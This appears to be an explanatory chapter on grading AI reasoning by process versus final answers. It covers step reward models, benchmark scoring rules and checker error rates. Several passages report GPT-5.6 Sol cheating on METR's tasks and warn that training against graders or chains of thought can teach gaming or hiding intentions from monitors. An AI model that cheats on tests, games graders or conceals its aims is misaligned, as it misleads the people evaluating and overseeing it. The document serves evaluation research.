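In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of grading on grade-school word problems. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and used a second model, the grader, to pick one. Human raters then looked for bad steps in solutions with correct answers.

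| Training | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating solutions written by people | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| The same, then rewarded by a step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models gave almost the same share of wrong answers, but the one trained only on final answers had bad steps behind its correct answers nearly three times as often. In one problem, the model had to find how many face masks someone used in two days at six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and correctly answered 12. The rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error, and 22.8% if one was enough.

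In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is right. They scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities, so a solution with step probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would score 0.405.

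This grader chose among many solutions to each of 500 problems, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 newer exam questions it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers. The two graders had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison using identical ones, and the grader trained on step labels did better again. The researchers scored the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the results show that grading steps helps to find right answers but don't measure how often the chosen solutions were sound.

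### Step graders in 2026

Step graders are now common. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, call them a key component of training and of the reasoning a model does when it answers. *Recycling Failures* (2026) treats choosing among finished solutions as their standard use, but uses one to locate wrong steps that a model can learn from.

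The main obstacle is still the cost of labels. One way around it is to take an unfinished solution, have a model complete it many times and count how often the final answer is right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explicitly distinguishes this measure from whether the last step was correct. In the circle problem, the step "assume that the number keeps doubling" leads to 16 almost every time, so this method would give it a high score even though it reaches the right answer by luck. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites evidence that labels from a model acting as a judge are better than labels from such sampling.

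Fan and colleagues train a grader without step labels. It reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only that prediction. A grader with 4 billion parameters, trained on 3,200 solutions, did well on a test of finding errors. The method presumably works because bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. But when a solution reaches the right answer despite a bad step, a grader that spots the step and therefore predicts a wrong answer gets no reward.

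Other developers replace the learned grader with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step graders are opaque and easy to game, and instead checks each operation against a declared specification. The checker in *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) tests a system's arithmetic and the origin of its citations while the system answers financial questions, without an answer key. Such programs make few mistakes in what they check, but they can check only what someone can specify in advance.

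### Two models with 80 correct answers

Suppose models A and B each get 80 of 100 questions right. Experts find that A reached 72 of its correct answers soundly and B only 40. The testers then change the questions slightly, for instance by using different numbers. Suppose each model is right again on 95% of the questions it had answered soundly and 50% of those it had got right by luck.

| | Model A | Model B |
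|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 80 |
| Sound ones | 72 | 40 |
| Lucky ones | 8 | 40 |
| Sound ones that survive the change | 68.4 | 38 |
| Lucky ones that survive the change | 4 | 20 |
| All that survive | 72.4 | 58 |

Outcome grading ranks the models equal, but someone who expects both to keep their 80 correct answers will be much more disappointed by B. If s is the number of sound answers, the number that survives is

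0.95s + 0.5(80 − s) = 40 + 0.45s

so each additional sound answer is worth a little under half a correct answer on the changed questions. The size of this advantage depends entirely on the two invented rates. If lucky answers also survived 95% of the time, as they might when a model has memorized a whole family of questions, the models would do equally well.

One way for a benchmark to report the difference is to score answers and steps separately. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines two scores for steps. The step validity rate is the average share of steps in a solution that pass a check. The verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step passes.

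The step validity rate can hide nearly all of the difference between A and B. Suppose every solution has ten steps and every lucky one contains one bad step. Among correct answers, the rate is then 99% for A and 95% for B. Both rates look excellent, even though half of B's correct answers depend on a mistake.

A joint score gives a point only if the answer is correct and the solution is sound. A gets 72 and B gets 40. The joint score measures what most people mean when they ask how good a model is at a kind of problem. It can be far below the usual score. In the olympiad study, the joint score was 39.7% and the usual score was 80.1%.

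But the joint score loses information too. A third model, C, might answer 40 questions soundly and say "I don't know" to the other 60. It would also get 40, although it never misled anyone, while B gave 20 wrong answers and 40 lucky ones. It is therefore better to report the joint score beside the share of correct answers and the share of wrong ones. (A benchmark could also subtract points for wrong answers, as the threshold rule does.)

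### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

A rule about process can change a headline figure by more than most differences between models. On June 26, 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

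METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It then calculated the model's time horizon under three rules.

| Rule for runs with cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

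The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

Counting the runs as successes is pure outcome grading, and it credits the model with an ability that those runs didn't demonstrate. Counting them as failures avoids this but may underestimate the model, which might have completed some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving them out isn't neutral either, because the excluded runs were not a random sample. Without them, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The suite already has few long tasks, with only 31 of its 228 tasks taking a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

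The standard scoring rule is the right one for someone who wants to know what the model has shown it can do within the task's rules. Someone worried about what it could do if it stopped cheating has reason to look at the wider range. The figure means little without the scoring rule, and applying the rule depends on detecting the cheating, since a run with undetected cheating counts as a success under all three scoring rules.

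### How well graders find bad steps

A joint score is only as reliable as the judgments about whether the process was sound. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of making these judgments. Their benchmark has 150 templates for engineering problems. A program fills in each template with new numbers and calculates the answer and every intermediate quantity, so graders can compare responses with a correct solution.

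One check recalculates a model's displayed arithmetic. Experts reviewed 189 of its flags and confirmed 171, or about 90%. A second check uses a language model to compare the remaining steps with the correct solution. Experts labeled 300 solutions step by step, and in those with correct answers they confirmed only 7 of the language model's 15 flags, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 70%. The best of three process reward models did worse on solutions with correct answers, where three out of every four of its flags were false.

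The arithmetic check and the judge also missed most of the bad steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers, finding only 36% between them. Gull and colleagues then took 60 clean solutions and misstated a rule or formula in each without changing any numbers. The automatic checks that work without a judge flagged none of these errors, and the four language models they tried as judges recognized at most about a third.

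Flags on correct answers from a strong model are especially hard to trust because most of those answers are sound. Suppose a grader flags 50% of lucky answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Most of its flags on model A would be false, since it would flag 4 of 8 lucky answers and about 7 of 72 sound ones. On model B, it would flag 20 of 40 lucky answers and 4 of 40 sound ones, so most flags would be correct. The grader would report about 69 sound answers for A and 56 for B, shrinking a real difference of 32 to about 13.

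EngTrace also reports a case close to the invented example. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 98.8% on final answers and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7%, but the arithmetic check flagged 0.6% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 14.3% of Claude's. Claude showed more calculations, so the check had more to flag, and the errors can be tiny, so the 14.3% doesn't mean that Claude got those answers by luck. In one of the paper's examples, a solution gives a value as 0.95300 when it should be 0.95263. In a separate study, the experts found 178 bad steps behind correct answers, and 175 of them were calculation slips. A rule that calls a solution unsound after any error treats a small arithmetic slip the same as a wrong law of physics, so testers should report the two separately.

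The checks also didn't cover the reasoning that some models produce separately before their answer. A model may have calculated the value correctly there and then copied or rounded it incorrectly when writing up its solution. If so, the written solution does contain an error, but the error played no part in producing the answer.

### Models that judge their own reasoning

Many systems ask a model to review its own work. Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) tested this on logic puzzles in *RiddleBench*. They gave QwQ 32B, an open-weight model from 2025, flawed reasoning that either it or DeepSeek-R1 had written.

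| Whose flawed reasoning | Flagged | Accepted | Ran out of space before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own (768 cases) | 17.3% | 67.7% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1's (648 cases) | 44.1% | 45.2% | 10.6% |

Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to a model's bias toward confirming its own work. That may be part of it, but a simpler explanation is that a model that misread a clue is likely to misread it again when it checks. The two sets of reasoning also differed, and some errors may have been easier to find than others. All the reasoning was flawed, so the test doesn't measure false alarms, and a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

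When Halder and colleagues asked the same model to reconsider flawed DeepSeek-R1 reasoning that it had accepted, it changed its verdict in only 4.4% of cases.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models from five companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some tests, a model must write an answer with a particular kind of reasoning, such as a right answer with a wrong reason, and then judge whether the result fits that description. A score of 1 means the model always agrees with itself, and 0 means it agrees as often as expected by chance. On the four tests about reasoning, average scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.79. The lowest appears to be for right answers with incomplete reasons, and incomplete reasoning is also the hardest flaw for a reader to notice.

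These scores measure agreement, not accuracy. If a model writes a good reason when asked for a bad one and then labels it bad, its two answers agree but are both wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found some evidence that agreement can even be a bad sign. On medical cases, models with higher agreement scores repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed as errors, even after allowing for the models' scores on a medical exam. An increase of 0.1 in agreement went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

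The study covered only ten models, though, and the relationship disappeared within each one. Knowing that a model agreed with itself more about one medical concept than another didn't help predict where it would make mistakes. The study doesn't show that consistency causes errors, but it also doesn't support the assumption that a model has reasoned well if it approves its own reasoning.

### Training against a process grader

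If step graders make so many mistakes, training a model to please one could produce steps that look good and aren't. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical reward for a step as

reward = log(the grader's estimate of the probability that the step is correct)

The model's penalty is 0.01 when the grader's estimate is 0.99 and 0.69 when it is 0.5. The formula doesn't include whether the step is actually correct, so the model can score higher either by writing better steps or by writing steps that the grader overrates. The textbook warns that the model may "learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

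EngTrace's planted errors suggest that a model rewarded by those judges would lose points for many of its arithmetic slips, but usually not for misstating a rule. It would also lose points for some correct steps that the judges wrongly flagged. Such training might therefore reduce arithmetic errors and raise the grader's scores without much change in whether the model applied the right rules.

Warnings about training against step graders are more common than direct evidence of harm. *VeriGate* (2026) states that models trained on step graders' scores can exploit quirks of the grader without reasoning better, and *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) makes a similar claim about agents that operate apps. Both cite earlier work for this. Uesato and colleagues ran a small test. Before they trained their model against the step grader, people found bad steps behind 3.5% of its correct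 answers. Afterwards the figure was 3.8%, a difference well within the disagreement between raters, so the training didn't visibly make the steps better or worse. The training was also mild, with at most five rounds of imitating the steps that the grader scored highest. Longer training would give a model more opportunities to find the grader's weaknesses.

An improvement in final answers wouldn't prove that a step grader helped. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* reports a 2025 finding that some Qwen models got much better at mathematics even when their rewards were random or wrong, while Llama and OLMo models did not. A developer who trained one of those Qwen models with a step grader could easily credit the grader with a gain it didn't cause.

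A better test is to add a second set of judges, preferably human experts, whose scores aren't used in training. If the training grader's scores rise and the second judges' scores don't, the model has learned to write steps that only look better.

Developers can also train against a chain of thought for another purpose, by penalizing a model when its reasoning reveals that it intends to break a rule. The model might then stop breaking rules, or it might stop mentioning them. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR credits OpenAI with refraining from training against the chain of thought, because this reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. METR found the visible misbehavior somewhat reassuring for this reason, as it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less, in case that model had learned to avoid detection.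 (OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

It is therefore safer to use a step grader to evaluate a model than to train it. Once developers have trained a model on a grader's scores, a high score from that grader is weak evidence that the model's steps are sound.

### An evaluation in five stages

Nwadike and colleagues propose that claims about a model's reasoning should state how strong the evidence is. At the lowest level, testers report only final answers. At the second, they also publish the reasoning but don't check it, which adds little evidence. At the third, they check the reasoning steps. Nwadike and colleagues also recommend generating new questions and altering steps to see whether the answer changes. Together with the tests of sources described earlier, these levels and measures give a practical order for an evaluation.

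Suppose a model reads a museum's report, which gives 1,200 visitors in 2024 and 1,500 in 2025. It has to state the percentage increase, and it answers 25%.

| Stage | In the museum example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the answer | 25% is correct | An answer key and one run |
| 2. Vary the question | Ask how much lower 2024 was than 2025 (20%) | New questions with known answers, and a run for each |
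| 3. Change the evidence | Replace 1,500 with 1,800 in the report (50%) | Control over what the model reads, and another run |
| 4. Grade the steps | Check 1,500 − 1,200 = 300 and 300 ÷ 1,200 = 0.25 | Experts, or a checker with a known error rate |
| 5. Test whether the steps mattered | Change 300 to 600 in the reasoning (50%) | The ability to edit the reasoning, and a run for each edit |

The first stage takes little work once an answer key exists. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, an answer took 1 to 4 tokens and a worked solution took hundreds.

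The second can take a lot of work to set up but little to repeat. Each of EngTrace's 150 templates needed approval from three experts, which took six rounds, but the program can now produce as many new problems as anyone wants. EngTrace used 15 versions of each template, so every model had to answer 2,250 questions. The share of templates on which a model got all 15 versions right ranged from 31% to 90%, a difference that one version of each would not have shown.

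Varying the question also removes some lucky answers before anyone has to read them. Half of model B's correct answers were sound, but of the 58 that were still correct after one change to the question, 38 were sound, or about two-thirds. If experts have time to grade only the answers that pass this test, they will find a higher share of sound answers than there is among all the correct ones. To estimate the overall share, they need a random sample of all the correct answers.

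Nwadike and colleagues object that a model that has practiced on 10,000 similar problems may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern rather than by what they call reasoning. This objection matters less for warrant, because a well-practiced method that correctly answers new versions of the question can still use the numbers in them.

The third stage catches a model that ignored the report and relied on a headline from memory saying visitors were up by a quarter. Testers can skip this stage for a question about pure mathematics, where there may be no evidence to change.

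Costs rise sharply at the fourth stage. Lightman and colleagues collected about 11 step labels per solution and needed people who could pass a screening test. A language model is much cheaper, but the EngTrace figures show why someone must first measure how often it is wrong on similar material. Nwadike and colleagues therefore prefer mechanical checks where they exist and treat judges' verdicts as weaker evidence.

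The fifth stage takes another 400 runs to test five steps in each of 80 correct answers. Testers also need a system that lets them replace part of the reasoning and continue from there, which many commercial services may not allow. Nwadike and colleagues score the share of edits that change the answer as expected. The direction of the change matters because an answer of 50% after the edit fits the altered step, while an answer of 31% may only mean that the edit disrupted the model's reasoning. If the answer stays at 25%, the model may have corrected the false 600, so testers should read the text after the edit before calling the step decorative.

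Few evaluations need all five stages. A company choosing a model to summarize its own reports gets most of what it needs from the first three. A school that wants to show the model's solutions to students needs the fourth. The fifth matters most when people plan to use the stated reasoning to learn how the model works or what it might do next.

### When answers are cheap to check

One might object that grading the process is unnecessary when anyone can check the answer. Suppose a model claims that 8,051 = 83 × 97. A user can multiply the two numbers in less than a minute. After that, it makes no difference to her whether the model found the factors by a clever method, remembered them or tried numbers at random.

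The objection is right about that answer. Her multiplication has become part of the process behind her belief, just as Lean's check was part of the process in the random proof generator case. Uesato and colleagues also recommend outcome grading when success can be measured reliably and completely, because it requires fewer labels and doesn't limit a model to methods that people already understand. A designer who can measure a chip's area and power consumption may not need to explain its layout.

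But the objection depends heavily on the word "complete". A program can quickly check whether code passes a set of tests, but the code may fail at everything the tests leave out. METR's three figures differ because systems that scored as successful on a task had not always succeeded at what the task was supposed to measure. Users' ratings are also easy to collect, but Uesato and colleagues point out that a system could raise them by manipulating the users.

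The objection also applies to answers that somebody has checked. People usually use a benchmark score to predict how a model will do on questions they haven't asked yet. On the changed versions of their 80 questions, model A gives about 8 wrong answers and model B gives 22. If a user checks every answer, she won't believe the wrong ones, but B will waste more of her time. If she stops checking because both models scored 80%, she will believe nearly three times as many false answers from B as from A.
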